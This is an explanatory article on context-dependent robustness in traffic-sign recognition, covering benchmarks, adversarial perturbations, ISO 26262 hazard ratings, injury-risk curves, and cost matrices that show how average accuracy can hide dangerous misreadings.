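# Context-dependent robustness in safety-critical vision: misread road signs and the limits of average scores

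## What does a traffic-sign recogniser do, and what is robustness?

A car's traffic-sign recogniser finds road signs in camera images and identifies each one. The Czech motoring article *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě?* (Auto.cz) describes the function as compulsory in new cars but still prone to error.

Some misreadings are much more dangerous than others. Reading a 70 km/h sign as 80 gives the driver a slightly wrong speed limit, but a car that reads a stop sign as 80 and acts on the reading can drive into crossing traffic. Robustness usually means a system's ability to keep giving right answers when conditions get worse or somebody tampers with the input. Context-dependent robustness is the narrower ability to avoid wrong answers that would cause harm in the car's current situation. Road signs are useful for studying it because each sign has a definite instruction and researchers have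 shared public test images since 2011.

### From the camera to the car

In an ordinary car, sign recognition begins with a camera behind the windscreen, near the rear-view mirror, and ends at the driver's display (Menon, 2026, *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*). Systems for automated driving can be more elaborate. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the chipmaker Qualcomm that adds LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

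The software first has to detect the sign by drawing a box around it in the image. The main obstacle is size, since a sign 200 metres away may fill only 10 by 10 pixels. A detector can miss a sign or box something that is not one. On a test drive through Prague with reporters from Auto.cz, a system from the supplier Valeo picked up a speed limit of 100 from a sticker on a bus in a built-up area. The main figure that Lazar and colleagues give for their pipeline, a miss ratio of 0.49% over 221,068 driving sequences, measures only detection. It is the share of signs that the system failed to find, and does not include signs it found but misread.

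The classifier then takes the contents of the box, scores every sign on a fixed list of classes, and reports the class with the highest score. A design outside the list still gets one of the listed names. A Valeo developer told Auto.cz that when Sweden redrew the running figures on its sign warning of children, the camera in Volvo cars misread it as a roadworks sign until engineers added the new version.

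A car sees each sign in many frames, and tracking links the boxes detected around it from one frame to the next. In the image, the sign moves slowly while it is far away, then grows and moves out of view quickly, so software that assumes steady motion tends to lose it. Lazar and colleagues run two motion models side by side, one that allows for acceleration and one that also allows the acceleration to change. On a set of deliberately hard scenes, tracking raised the share of boxes that held a sign from 0.66 to 0.71 compared with single frames, while the share of signs found rose only from 0.73 to 0.74. Tracking also lets the system combine its readings of a sign across frames, so one bad frame need not determine the result.

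A correctly read sign may not apply to the car. The Qualcomm pipeline sorts signs into readable, unreadable and seen from behind, then classifies the readable ones in detail. It also uses lane geometry from a map to discard signs for neighbouring roads. Signs more than 100 metres away do not yet count as relevant. At 108 km/h, that distance leaves about 3.3 seconds to react.

Maps also provide the speed limit, but they sometimes disagree with the camera because most car maps do not update online and become outdated. Auto.cz reports that the carmaker chooses which source its system gives more weight to. Volvo's cars change the priority with the situation, according to Playtech's *Recunoașterea indicatoarelor afișează limite greșite*. A map can supply the correct limit when the camera misses a sign, for instance when a branch hides it on a motorway slip road. It can also override a correct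 camera reading where roadworks have brought a temporary limit.

The effect of an error depends on which part of the car receives it. A wrong speed limit on a display misinforms a driver who can still look at the road. In intelligent speed assistance, which warns the driver or limits the car's speed, the error can set off a false alarm. It also affects adaptive cruise control if that is switched on. An automated driving system passes the reading to its motion planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed.

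### Naming an error by its two ends

A confusion matrix is a table that shows, for each true class, how often the classifier reported each class. The one below uses invented counts for three signs, with 100 images of each.

| True sign | Reported as stop | Reported as 50 km/h | Reported as 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| 50 km/h | 0 | 95 | 5 |
| 80 km/h | 0 | 4 | 96 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. Accuracy is their share of all the images, which is (98 + 95 + 96) / 300, or 96.3%. Every other cell counts one kind of confusion, defined by its source class (the true sign) and its target class (the sign the system reports). In the top right cell, the source class is stop and the target class is 80 km/h. The reverse confusion, an 80 km/h sign reported as stop, is in the bottom left cell and has different consequences on the road.

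Nine of the eleven errors here are mix-ups between two speed limits, and the other two are stop signs reported as 80. Accuracy counts all eleven equally. A cost matrix, a table of the same shape with a number for harm in each cell, would distinguish them by how much harm they do.

### Robustness to weather and robustness to an opponent

A natural disturbance is anything that unintentionally degrades the image. Menon lists rain, snow, glare, a dirty or fogged windscreen, and signs that are faded, bent or hidden. These disturbances affect some signs more than others. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011), in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, found that blur and low resolution in photographs of German signs led to mix-ups among speed limits, whose numerals are hard to tell apart. Stickers and spray paint often defaced the blue arrow signs that tell drivers which side to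 pass on, because road authorities mount them close to the ground.

Researchers test this kind of robustness by fixing a condition and counting a model's correct answers under it. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, for example, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) score models separately on test images smaller than 30 by 30 pixels.

An adversarial perturbation is a change chosen to make the model err. In the laboratory, the attacker usually alters the digital image and must keep the change within a small limit, called a norm bound. A digital colour image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. A bound of 8/255 lets the attacker change each number by up to 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all the numbers in the image at once, choosing whether to raise or lower each one.

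Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, write the bound as ‖x̃ − x₀‖ ≤ ε, where x₀ is the original image, x̃ the altered one and ε the limit. With the "infinity" norm, the left-hand side is the largest change to any single value. Other norms add up the changes over the whole image, so a large change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere.

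The simplest attack that Yan and Yin describe, the fast gradient sign method, needs access to the model's inner workings. It computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value pushes the model towards error, and then moves each value by the full allowance ε in that direction: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇g(x)), where g measures the attacker's progress. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls back any value that exceeds the limit. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Group-based Robustness* that such attacks nearly always succeed against models without special training.

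Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated disturbance or attack. If 60 of 100 sign images survive an attack bounded at 8/255, robust accuracy at that bound is 60%. The figure means little without the attack that produced it, since a better attack may break some of the 60. (Certified robustness replaces the attack with a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the answer.)

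It also matters what the attacker has to achieve.

- **Untargeted robustness** is resistance to attacks that count any wrong answer as success: the attacker wins if the stop sign comes out as anything else, whether "no entry" or 80.
- **Targeted robustness** is resistance to attacks that count only one chosen wrong answer as success: the attacker wins only if the stop sign comes out as 80.

If no untargeted attack within the bound can make a model misclassify an image, no targeted attack within the bound can either, because a targeted attack also has to produce a wrong answer. The converse does not hold, because a model under attack may never misread a particular stop sign as an 80 but easily misread it as "no entry". Researchers can also pick the target at random from the wrong classes, a practice Lin and colleagues describe, and then the target for a stop sign is as likely to be "crossing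 deer" as 80.

### The German benchmark

Much of the research on these measures uses one collection of images, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe building it from about ten hours of daytime video recorded on German roads in March, October and November 2010. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes, then discarded signs with fewer than 30 images and classes with fewer than nine usable signs. They kept 30 images of each remaining sign, so that signs the car passed slowly would not fill the set with nearly identical images.

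That left 51,840 images in 43 classes. The selection removed 27 of the original 70 classes, mostly those of rarer signs. The remaining classes vary widely in size, and speed limits make up a third of the images. Each image is a close crop around one sign, and the test images are shuffled, without their original frame sequences.

The benchmark began as a competition. In the first round, in 2011, the best entry classified 98.98% of the images correctly. For the final, Stallkamp and colleagues also tested people on the 12,630 test images. Thirty-two volunteers, who divided the images among them, averaged 98.84%. The best of eight candidates in a trial then classified the whole set alone, over several sessions, and scored 99.22%. The only program to beat that person was a committee of convolutional neural networks, which combined their votes and scored 99.46%. A much simpler statistical classifier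 scored 95.68%.

The scoring counted every error the same, whichever sign was misread and whatever it was mistaken for. The organisers reasoned that every sign is equally important, however often it appears. Their confusion matrices, with the true class in the rows and the assigned class in the columns, show which signs were mistaken for which. For nearly all the entrants, and for the people, errors clustered in two blocks, one among the speed limits and one among the triangular danger signs. The classifiers mostly got the outline right and the number or pictogram wrong. More than 70% of the best person's errors were on speed limits. Over 15% of the committee's errors came from one overexposed right-of-way sign, its yellow centre washed out.

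These results are more than a decade old, and the test has had little room for improvement since. The top entry on the leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik, the Bochum institute behind the benchmark, is 99.71%, which is about thirty more correct images out of 12,630 than 99.46%. A near-perfect score today is evidence that a model can tell 43 types of German sign apart in daylight after another system has found and cropped them. That is a reasonable minimum for a new classifier, and a model that fell well short of it would have a fault worth finding.

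A high benchmark score is weak evidence of how well a car will read signs on the road. The benchmark doesn't test detection, tracking, resolving conflicts with map data, night driving or foreign signs. Zhao and colleagues, whose own dataset has 454 classes, caution that high benchmark accuracy need not carry over to real driving. The Qualcomm work shows how much a change of country can matter, though for detection rather than classification. Lazar and colleagues trained a detector on data from 14 European countries. On further data from the same source, it scored 0.55 in average precision, a combined measure of signs found and false boxes avoided. On recordings from more than 60 countries, made with identical sensors, it scored 0.38. Training on the wider data raised that score to 0.65, so the narrower training data accounted for much of the shortfall.

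A clean score is even weaker evidence of how a classifier will perform against an attacker. The test images include ordinary blur, glare and graffiti, but no changes computed to fool the model being tested. A classifier with no special training can score above 99% on GTSRB and still get almost every image wrong when an attacker can shift each pixel value by up to 8 steps.

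## Which misread signs are dangerous?

A confusion between two signs is dangerous if it can lead to serious harm in a stated driving context, so a description of it has to include the context as well as the signs. If a car reads a stop sign as an 80 km/h sign, the error can cause a fatal crash at a busy crossroads but have no effect at an empty one. The result also depends on whether the reading goes to a display or to the motor and brakes.

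It still matters which two things the car confuses, for other objects as well as signs. In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) use German traffic law to work out which kinds of object an automated car has to tell apart. They point out that mistaking a person for a pole may be critical, while mistaking a tree for one may not matter.

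### Four misreadings compared

A car that reads a stop sign as an 80 speed limit misses the instruction to stop and may also speed up. Most of the danger comes from missing the instruction, because a car that read the same sign as "go right" could also drive over the stop line without stopping.

A car that reads 30 as 80 may drive at 80 along a street where people cross on foot, and the danger lasts as long as it keeps the wrong limit. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, rated the severity of every possible confusion among the 43 GTSRB signs as 0, 1 or 2. Their example of level 2, an error that may lead to a serious accident, is 30 read as 80.

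A car that reads an 80 sign as 30 on a busy motorway brakes for no reason the driver behind can see. Lin and colleagues describe an attacker who exploits this to get a car hit from behind. The attacker alters speed-limit signs so that the car reads either a command to stop or a limit of no more than half the true one. For a 60 sign, the misreadings that serve the attacker are "stop", "no entry", "no vehicles", 20 and 30. For a 120 sign, 50 and 60 also qualify. Reading 80 as 30 is dangerous by this rule, which comes from reasoning about traffic and not from crash records. On an empty motorway, the same misreading only delays the occupants by a few minutes.

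Confusing one warning sign with another is usually harmless. Gao and colleagues give level 0 to a pedestrian crossing sign read as a school crossing, since the driver should watch for people in either case. More generally, under the method of Mori and colleagues, a car can obey the law without distinguishing two kinds of object if the law requires the same behaviour towards both. But warning signs are not fully interchangeable, because drivers look at the road surface when they expect bumps and at the pavement when they expect children.

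Reversing a confusion changes who is at risk. A 30 read as 80 endangers people on foot in front of the car, while an 80 read as 30 endangers the car's occupants and those in the vehicle behind. Mori and colleagues similarly note that mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the opposite error. They add that earlier work often measured severity as a distance between classes, which is the same in both directions. Gao and colleagues rate each direction separately, but still give level 2 to both 60 read as 120 and 120 read as 60. That is defensible on a three-level scale because either error could cause a serious crash, but the shared rating doesn't show how the two crashes differ.

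### Missed signs and signs that are not there

When a car misses a sign, it keeps following the previous one, so the harm depends on what the previous sign was. A car that misses a 30 km/h sign drives 20 km/h too fast if the earlier limit was 50, and 70 km/h too fast if it was 100. Missing a stop sign has much the same effect as reading it as a speed limit, except that the car has no new reason to accelerate. Gao and colleagues list "no output" as a separate failure from misclassification, but they rate the severity of misclassification only.

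A phantom sign is one that the system reports where no sign applies, such as the speed limit of 100 that Valeo's system read from a sticker on a bus. The harm depends on which sign is reported and where. A phantom 100 in a town allows the car to drive dangerously fast, and a phantom stop sign on a motorway can make it brake in front of other traffic.

The two errors also differ in how easily the car can correct them. Map data can supply the speed limit when the car misses a sign, but a phantom or misread sign gives the car a wrong value that may conflict with the map.

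A confusion matrix can include both missed signs and reports of signs that aren't there if it has an extra column for "nothing reported" and an extra row for "no sign". GTSRB has no data for either, because it does not test detection.

### What changes the harm

Road type largely determines what the car could hit. Jurewicz reproduces a 2005 model by Wramborg in which a crash has a 10% chance of killing someone at 30 km/h when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, at 50 km/h in a side impact and at 70 km/h in a head-on collision. An extra 20 km/h can therefore matter more on a street full of pedestrians than on a road with a barrier between the lanes.

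Traffic matters most when a misread sign makes the car slow down. At 80 km/h a vehicle covers about 22 metres every second, so a driver who follows closely and takes a second to react has little room left. When a misread sign makes the car go too fast, the danger depends mainly on how many people and vehicles cross its path.

How the car uses the reading can matter as much as the road. The draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US crash-research body, distinguishes advisory speed assistance, which only warns the driver, from active systems, which make the accelerator harder to press or limit power. Drivers can typically override active systems. Neither kind pushes the car to go faster. A system that reads 30 as 80 fails to warn or restrain the driver, who still chooses the speed, while one that reads 80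 as 30 warns or intervenes when it shouldn't. Adaptive cruise control that takes its target speed from signs can speed the car up after the first error and slow it down after the second.

Other information may correct a misread sign or prevent the harm it would cause. A driver can see a junction even if the display shows 80, and a map can show that a residential street is unlikely to have that limit. Radar or a second camera may detect the crossing lorry and trigger the brakes, even if the car still has the sign wrong. An error at long range also does no damage if the car corrects it before it has to act. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kamale and colleagues, 2023) models a car whose readings improve as it approaches the sign.

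### How the car industry rates hazards

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, already gives carmakers a method for combining such factors, called hazard analysis and risk assessment. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes how engineers list the ways a function could malfunction, place each malfunction in a driving situation where it could cause harm, and rate the result on three scales.

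| Scale | What engineers rate | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly the event could hurt people | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | How often the car is in that situation | E0: almost never | E4: very frequently |
| Controllability | Whether the driver or others can avoid the harm | C0: easily | C3: with difficulty or not at all |

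Exposure measures how often a car is in a given situation, such as driving along streets with pedestrians. It does not include the error rate, such as how often the classifier misreads a 30 sign there, because the analysis assumes the malfunction occurs.

A fixed table converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how strict the development process must be. The levels run from A to D, with "QM" below them for hazards that ordinary quality management can handle. If all three classes are above zero, their sum gives the same result as the table: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM.

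If a driverless car in a town reads a 30 sign as 80, a reasonable rating is S3 for severity, because hitting a pedestrian at that speed is often fatal, E4 for exposure, because town driving is common, and C3 for controllability, because nobody is at the wheel. The sum is 10, or ASIL D. If the car only displays the limit and an attentive driver can easily ignore it, the same misreading might rate C1 for controllability, which lowers the sum to 8, or ASIL B. *On the Application of ISO 26262* notes that controllability generally rises to C3 once a car drives itself without relying on constant human supervision.

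The three ratings are based on different kinds of evidence. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), engineers can take severity from tables of vehicle speeds and collision types, and exposure from a catalogue of driving situations that the German carmakers' association compiled from statistics. For controllability, they may rely on the judgement of experienced testers, supported by statistics.

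The classes are also coarse. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language-model-assisted hazard analysis, compares against a simple rule-based method that assigns S3 to any case involving a pedestrian or cyclist and uses the difference in speed only for other road users. Giving all those pedestrian and cyclist cases S3 is cautious for hazard analysis, but it doesn't distinguish a 30 sign misread as 50 from one misread as 80.

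### Errors without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. But a classifier can misread a stop sign in low sun while every component works as designed. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault, under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. A summary by the company Tudoor lists limits of perception, incomplete specifications and gaps in the training data as typical causes in AI systems.

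According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), SOTIF analysis reuses the scales for severity, exposure and controllability, and adds acceptance criteria. One possible criterion is a maximum crash rate for each severity class, perhaps expressed as an average distance between crashes. Engineers can then work back from that rate to the highest acceptable chance of dangerous behaviour in a given situation.

For example, suppose a car meets a stop sign with crossing traffic once every 100 km, and its maker allows one failure to stop in 10 million km. The car meets that situation 100,000 times over that distance, so it may fail at most once in 100,000 encounters. The 12,630 GTSRB test images are too few to check a rate that low, and only some of them show stop signs.

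The more recent ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with AI directly. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour that results from "output insufficiencies" in AI components, such as a misread stop sign, as well as from systematic errors and random hardware errors. UL, a safety certification company, says the document extends the two older standards because neither addresses the specific malfunctions and development process of machine learning. An ISO draft has sections on limiting output insufficiencies and on choosing metrics and thresholds. The document focuses on machine learning in general, and ISO states that it does not cover specific methods such as deep neural networks in detail.

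### Estimating severity from speed

Crash data can make the severity rating finer than four classes. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Because injury databases contain too many severe crashes, they weighted the cases to match national figures. They then fitted curves that relate the speed at impact to the chance of injury. For a pedestrian and vehicle with the sample's average characteristics, their formula for the chance of death is

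p = 1 / (1 + e^(3.280 − 0.123 × (v − 42.79))),

where v is the impact speed in km/h. At 30 km/h it gives just under 1%, and at 80 km/h about 79%. Their matching formula for serious or fatal injury gives about 16% and 95%. The risk of death reaches 10% at about 50 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h, so even reading 30 as 50 could raise it roughly tenfold.

These figures are for impact speed, which is often lower than travel speed because drivers and automatic systems brake. If a car travelling at 80 km/h slows to 60 km/h before it hits someone, the formula gives about 24% instead of 79%. The sample also has relatively few high-speed impacts, since the middle half were between 19 and 61 km/h.

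American vehicles tend to have taller fronts than European ones. The estimate at 80 km/h falls to about 69% for the hood height of the median passenger car in the sample, although the effect of height on deaths was not statistically significant. Wramborg's older model gives a much higher risk of death at low speed, 10% at 30 km/h. The choice of curve can therefore change the estimated harm by a factor of ten, though both curves rise steeply with speed.

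When a car misreads an 80 sign as 30, the severity has to be calculated differently, because the likely crash is a collision from behind. *STEAM & MoSAFE* recommends estimating the severity of collisions from each vehicle's change in speed. If a car at 80 km/h hits one of equal mass at 30 and they move on together, both end up at 55, so each changes speed by 25 km/h. That crash is far less likely to kill than hitting a pedestrian at 80 km/h. If a heavy lorry hits the slower car instead, the car's speed changes by nearly 50 km/h.

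### A small cost matrix

Estimates like these can fill the cells of a cost matrix. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) allows costs to be either graded or set to 1 or 0 according to whether a confusion matters. The example below uses graded costs for a car that sets its own speed from signs, with no driver watching and no map to correct it. The stop sign is at a busy crossroads, the 30 sign in a street with many pedestrians, and the 80 sign on a busy motorway.

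We measure the danger of each type of misreading by the expected number of deaths per 1,000 such misreadings. This is the chance that a misreading leads to a crash, multiplied by the chance that the crash is fatal, multiplied by 1,000. The chance that a crash is fatal represents severity. The chance of a crash combines exposure and controllability, and we invented its values for illustration.

Suppose one in ten misreadings of a stop sign as 80 leads to a side impact. Wramborg's model gives a 10% chance of death at 50 km/h, so the expected number of deaths per 1,000 misreadings is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10. If a car that reads 30 as 80 hits a pedestrian once in 100 misreadings, Monfort and Mueller's 79% chance of death gives about 8. For 80 read as 30, a crash once in 50 misreadings and a 1% chance of death give 0.2, but both of those inputs are guesses.

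| True sign | Reported as stop | Reported as 30 km/h | Reported as 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 2 (J) | 10 (D) |
| 30 km/h | 0.1 (J) | 0 | 8 (D) |
| 80 km/h | 2 (J) | 0.2 (J) | 0 |

D marks a cost for which the chance of death comes from a published model or crash data, but the chance of a crash is a judgement. J marks a cost based on judgement alone. If two warning signs call for the same behaviour, misreading either one as the other would have a cost at or near 0.

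The entries in the matrix depend on context. On an empty motorway, the entries for reading 80 as 30 or as stop fall almost to zero, while the entry for reading 30 as 80 in town stays the same. With an attentive driver, the entries for misreading a stop sign fall sharply, because the driver can see the junction. If automatic braking reduces the speed at which the car hits a pedestrian to 60 km/h, the entry for reading 30 as 80 falls from 8 to about 2.4.

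### Are the numbers arbitrary?

A critic can object that such numbers are arbitrary, and published matrices partly support this objection. Gao and colleagues define level 0 as no safety risk, but in a sample of their ratings they give that level to a stop sign read as a general danger warning or as "go right". A car that acted on either reading could cross a junction without stopping. In a second dataset, they rate a stop sign read as "front or right" at level 1. To penalise serious errors more heavily, they also convert levels 0, 1 and 2 into scores of 0, 1 and 10, so one serious confusion counts as much as ten minor ones.

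People can also disagree about whose harm to count. Liu and colleagues use estimates of fines and vehicle damage to assign costs, in thousands of euros, to confusions among ten GTSRB signs, and call the values "user-specific". Zhang and Evans define cost as potential harm to whoever deploys the model. A cost matrix based on a carmaker's losses may rank confusions differently from one based on pedestrians' injuries. Mori and colleagues base some of their choices on a more public standard, the penalties in German traffic law, which generally increase from a simple violation through obstruction to property damage and injury. But how seriously the law treats an offence is only a rough guide to the chance of a crash.

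Weighting all errors equally is also a choice. Plain accuracy corresponds to a cost matrix with 1 in every cell off the diagonal. It gives the same weight to misreading a school crossing sign as a cycle crossing and misreading a stop sign as an 80 limit, which is harder to defend than most of the rough estimates above. If the costs are explicit, a critic can at least correct a particular cell and see whether the result changes.

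Some conclusions hold even if the costs change a lot. In the example, if the cost of reading stop as 80 is halved and the cost of reading 80 as 30 is doubled, the first is still more than ten times the second. But costs of 10 and 8 are much too close to support a ranking. An evaluator who distrusts graded costs can use the 1 or 0 that Zhang and Evans allow, and decide only which confusions matter. That decision still depends on context, because reading 80 as 30 deserves a 1 on a busy motorway and a 0 on an empty one.

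## How can a high average hide dangerous confusions?

Robust accuracy gives every error the same weight. A model can therefore score well by avoiding many harmless confusions, even if it makes most of the dangerous ones. Weighting each error by the harm it could cause can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Accuracy and expected cost

Take a test with N disturbed images of signs, and let Nᵢⱼ be the number of images of sign i that the model reports as sign j. The errors are the cells of the confusion matrix where i and j differ, so

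robust accuracy = 1 − (1/N) × Σ Nᵢⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j.

Expected cost is the same sum with a cost cᵢⱼ, taken from the cost matrix, on each term:

expected cost = (1/N) × Σ cᵢⱼ Nᵢⱼ.

This is the average harm per image, so lower is better. Ferrer (2022) shows in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* that it equals the error rate, or 1 minus accuracy, if every error has a cost of 1. Statistics textbooks have long included expected cost, but machine-learning researchers rarely use its general form, according to Ferrer (2025) in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*.

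### Two models on a thousand images

In this invented example, two models classify 1,000 disturbed images: 100 stop signs, 300 "30" signs and 600 "80" signs. Each model misreads each type of sign in only one way. The penalties for these errors are also invented.

| Confusion | Images of the true sign | Cost per error | Errors, model A | Errors, model B | Cost, model A | Cost, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
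| Stop read as 80 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 30 read as 80 | 300 | 20 | 30 | 3 | 600 | 60 |
| 80 read as 60 | 600 | 1 | 60 | 145 | 60 | 145 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 100 | 150 | 1,660 | 405 |

Model A has a robust accuracy of 90% overall and in every class, so splitting the score by class reveals no weakness. Model B has a robust accuracy of 85% overall, with 98% on stop signs and 99% on speed-limit-30 signs, but only 75.8% on speed-limit-80 signs.

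A's errors do more harm than B's, with harm totals of 1,660 and 405, or 1.66 and about 0.41 per image. Yet a buyer who compares overall accuracy would choose A, and so would a more cautious buyer who compares each model's worst class, where A leads by a wider margin, 90% to 75.8%. Worst-class accuracy measures only how often a model misreads its weakest class, and B's errors on its weakest class do little harm.

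The result doesn't depend on the round numbers in the table. The cost matrix in the previous section has a cost of 10 for stop read as 80 and 8 for 30 read as 80. It has no entry for 80 read as 60, but that cost should be no higher than the 0.2 for 80 read as 30. With these three values, the total cost is 352 for A's errors and 73 for B's.

A total of 405 means little without a baseline. Ferrer suggests dividing a system's cost by that of the lowest-cost system that ignores the image and always gives the same answer. A result above 1 means the classifier does more harm than that fixed answer would. In this example, always answering 80 would cost 100 × 100 + 300 × 20 = 16,000, so both models do far better than this particular fixed answer.

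### The break-even point

Suppose both dangerous confusions carry the same penalty, c, and reading 80 as 60 carries a penalty of 1. Model A makes 40 dangerous errors and 60 harmless ones, so its total penalty is 40c + 60. Model B makes 5 dangerous errors and 145 harmless ones, so its total is 5c + 145. The totals are equal when 35c = 85, or c ≈ 2.4, and B's is lower at any higher value of c. At c = 2, A's total is 140 and B's is 155. At c = 3, A's is 180 and B's is 160.

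An evaluator choosing between these models therefore only needs to decide whether reading a stop sign or a 30 sign as 80 is more than about 2.4 times as bad as reading 80 as 60. If the two dangerous confusions are not equally bad, with the stop sign error s times as bad as reading 80 as 60 and the 30 sign error t times as bad, B is the better choice whenever 8s + 27t exceeds 85.

*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* describes the same kind of tie geometrically for two-class classifiers. It plots each classifier by its true and false positive rates, and all classifiers on one "iso-performance line" have equal expected cost.

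Expected cost also depends on the mix of signs on the road. Ferrer rewrites it as Σ cᵢⱼ Pᵢ Rᵢⱼ, where Pᵢ is the share of signs that belong to class i and Rᵢⱼ is the share of class i signs that the model reports as j. An evaluator can keep the test's error rates, Rᵢⱼ, and replace its Pᵢ values with those for the signs the car will meet.

Neither model is safer everywhere. In a town where 20% of the signs are stop signs, 70% are 30 signs and 10% are 80 signs, B's accuracy rises to 96.5% while A's stays at 90%. B's average harm per sign is also much lower there, at about 0.56 against A's 3.41. On a motorway where every sign is an 80, A is better on both measures, because it makes fewer errors and all the errors are harmless.

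### Classes and objects of unequal size

Errors on a rare sign have little effect on an overall average. If only 10 of 1,000 test images show stop signs, a model can misread all 10 and still score 99%.

Balanced accuracy, the plain average of the accuracies for each class, gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. In the example it is 90% for A and 90.9% for B, so it narrowly favours B, which has the lower expected cost. Ferrer shows that it is equivalent to making the cost of an error inversely proportional to how common the true sign is. An error on a stop sign then counts six times as much as an error on an "80" sign, only because the test has a sixth as many stop signs. But a sign's rarity is a poor guide to how dangerous it is to misread. If B read 17 more "80" signs as "60", the two models would tie on balanced accuracy, although B's total cost would rise only from 405 to 422.

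Averages can hide weak classes even when the classes are the same size. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) splits a certified robustness score by class. For each image, the score estimates how large a change the model's answer is guaranteed to withstand. Of 17 models for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equal-sized classes, 13 were weakest on cats. One model scored 0.49 overall but 0.65 for cars and 0.22 for cats. Models with higher overall scores also tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes.

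Shah and colleagues also tested five ImageNet models, which sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Two scored zero on at least one class despite a positive overall score. A zero means the method gave no guarantee for that class, though attacks on it might still sometimes fail. The researchers propose reporting the lowest class score, which would expose such a gap. But that score doesn't depend on which wrong answer the model gives, which is also why worst-class accuracy favoured model A in the example.

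An average can hide errors on small objects, just as it can hide errors on rare classes. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity attacked models that label every pixel of an image with the kind of object it belongs to. One model still labelled 71.84% of pixels correctly under attack. The overlap between its labelled regions and the true ones was 32.79% when the researchers pooled each class over all the images, but 13.20% when they scored each image separately and then averaged. Without an attack, the two overlap scores were close, at about 72% and 74%.

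Halmosi and colleagues attribute the gap to small objects, which the attacks often erased while large ones partly survived. Pooling gives large objects more weight because they have more pixels. They didn't test road signs, but a distant sign is also a small object in a large image.

### Different wrong answers

An overall robustness score also combines all the wrong answers a model could give for the same image. Zhang and Evans separated them for a model that reads handwritten digits, which they had trained to resist every confusion equally. For 13.80% of the test images, they could not guarantee that the model would resist every perturbation within a set limit. When they measured each confusion separately, they could not rule out a change from 1 to 9 for 0.26% of the 1s, compared with about 10% of the 9s for a change from 9 to 4.

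Digits that look alike were generally easier to confuse. If the same holds for signs, misreading a 30 sign as an 80 will be harder to prevent than misreading a stop sign as an 80, and both errors are dangerous.

Choosing an attack's target classes at random can hide a weakness almost completely. GTSRB has 43 classes, so a stop sign has 42 possible wrong answers. Suppose an attacker can always make a model classify a stop sign as an 80 km/h speed limit, but never as any of the other 41 classes. In a test with random targets, the attack succeeds on average once in 42 attempts, or about 2.4% of the time.

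Untargeted attacks create a different problem because they stop at the first wrong answer they find. The confusion matrix may then show a stop sign read as "no entry" when the attacker could also have made the model read it as an 80 speed limit. In bad weather a model gives one answer per image, which can be used to calculate expected cost, but under attack an evaluator has to consider every answer the attacker could produce. Zhang and Evans do this by adding up, for each image, the costs of all the wrong answers they cannot rule out.

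The average cost per error is also misleading, because a model can lower it by making more low-cost errors. It is 16.6 for model A and 2.7 for model B. If A also misread 80 as 60 on another 100 signs, its total cost would rise from 1,660 to 1,760, but its cost per error would fall to 8.8.

*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) reports this effect in real classifiers. Some training methods meant to make mistakes milder lowered the average severity per mistake largely by adding many mild mistakes, while severe mistakes stayed about as common. Expected cost avoids this problem because it divides the total cost by the number of images rather than the number of mistakes.

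### Weather and other corruptions

Tests of natural disturbances often average over types of disturbance too. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced an influential early example, ImageNet-C. It consists of ImageNet test photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow, motion blur and image compression, each at five levels of severity.

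For each corruption, they add up a model's error rates over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network:

corruption error = Σ (model's error rate) / Σ (AlexNet's error rate).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 results, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps corruptions that are hard for every model from dominating the average.

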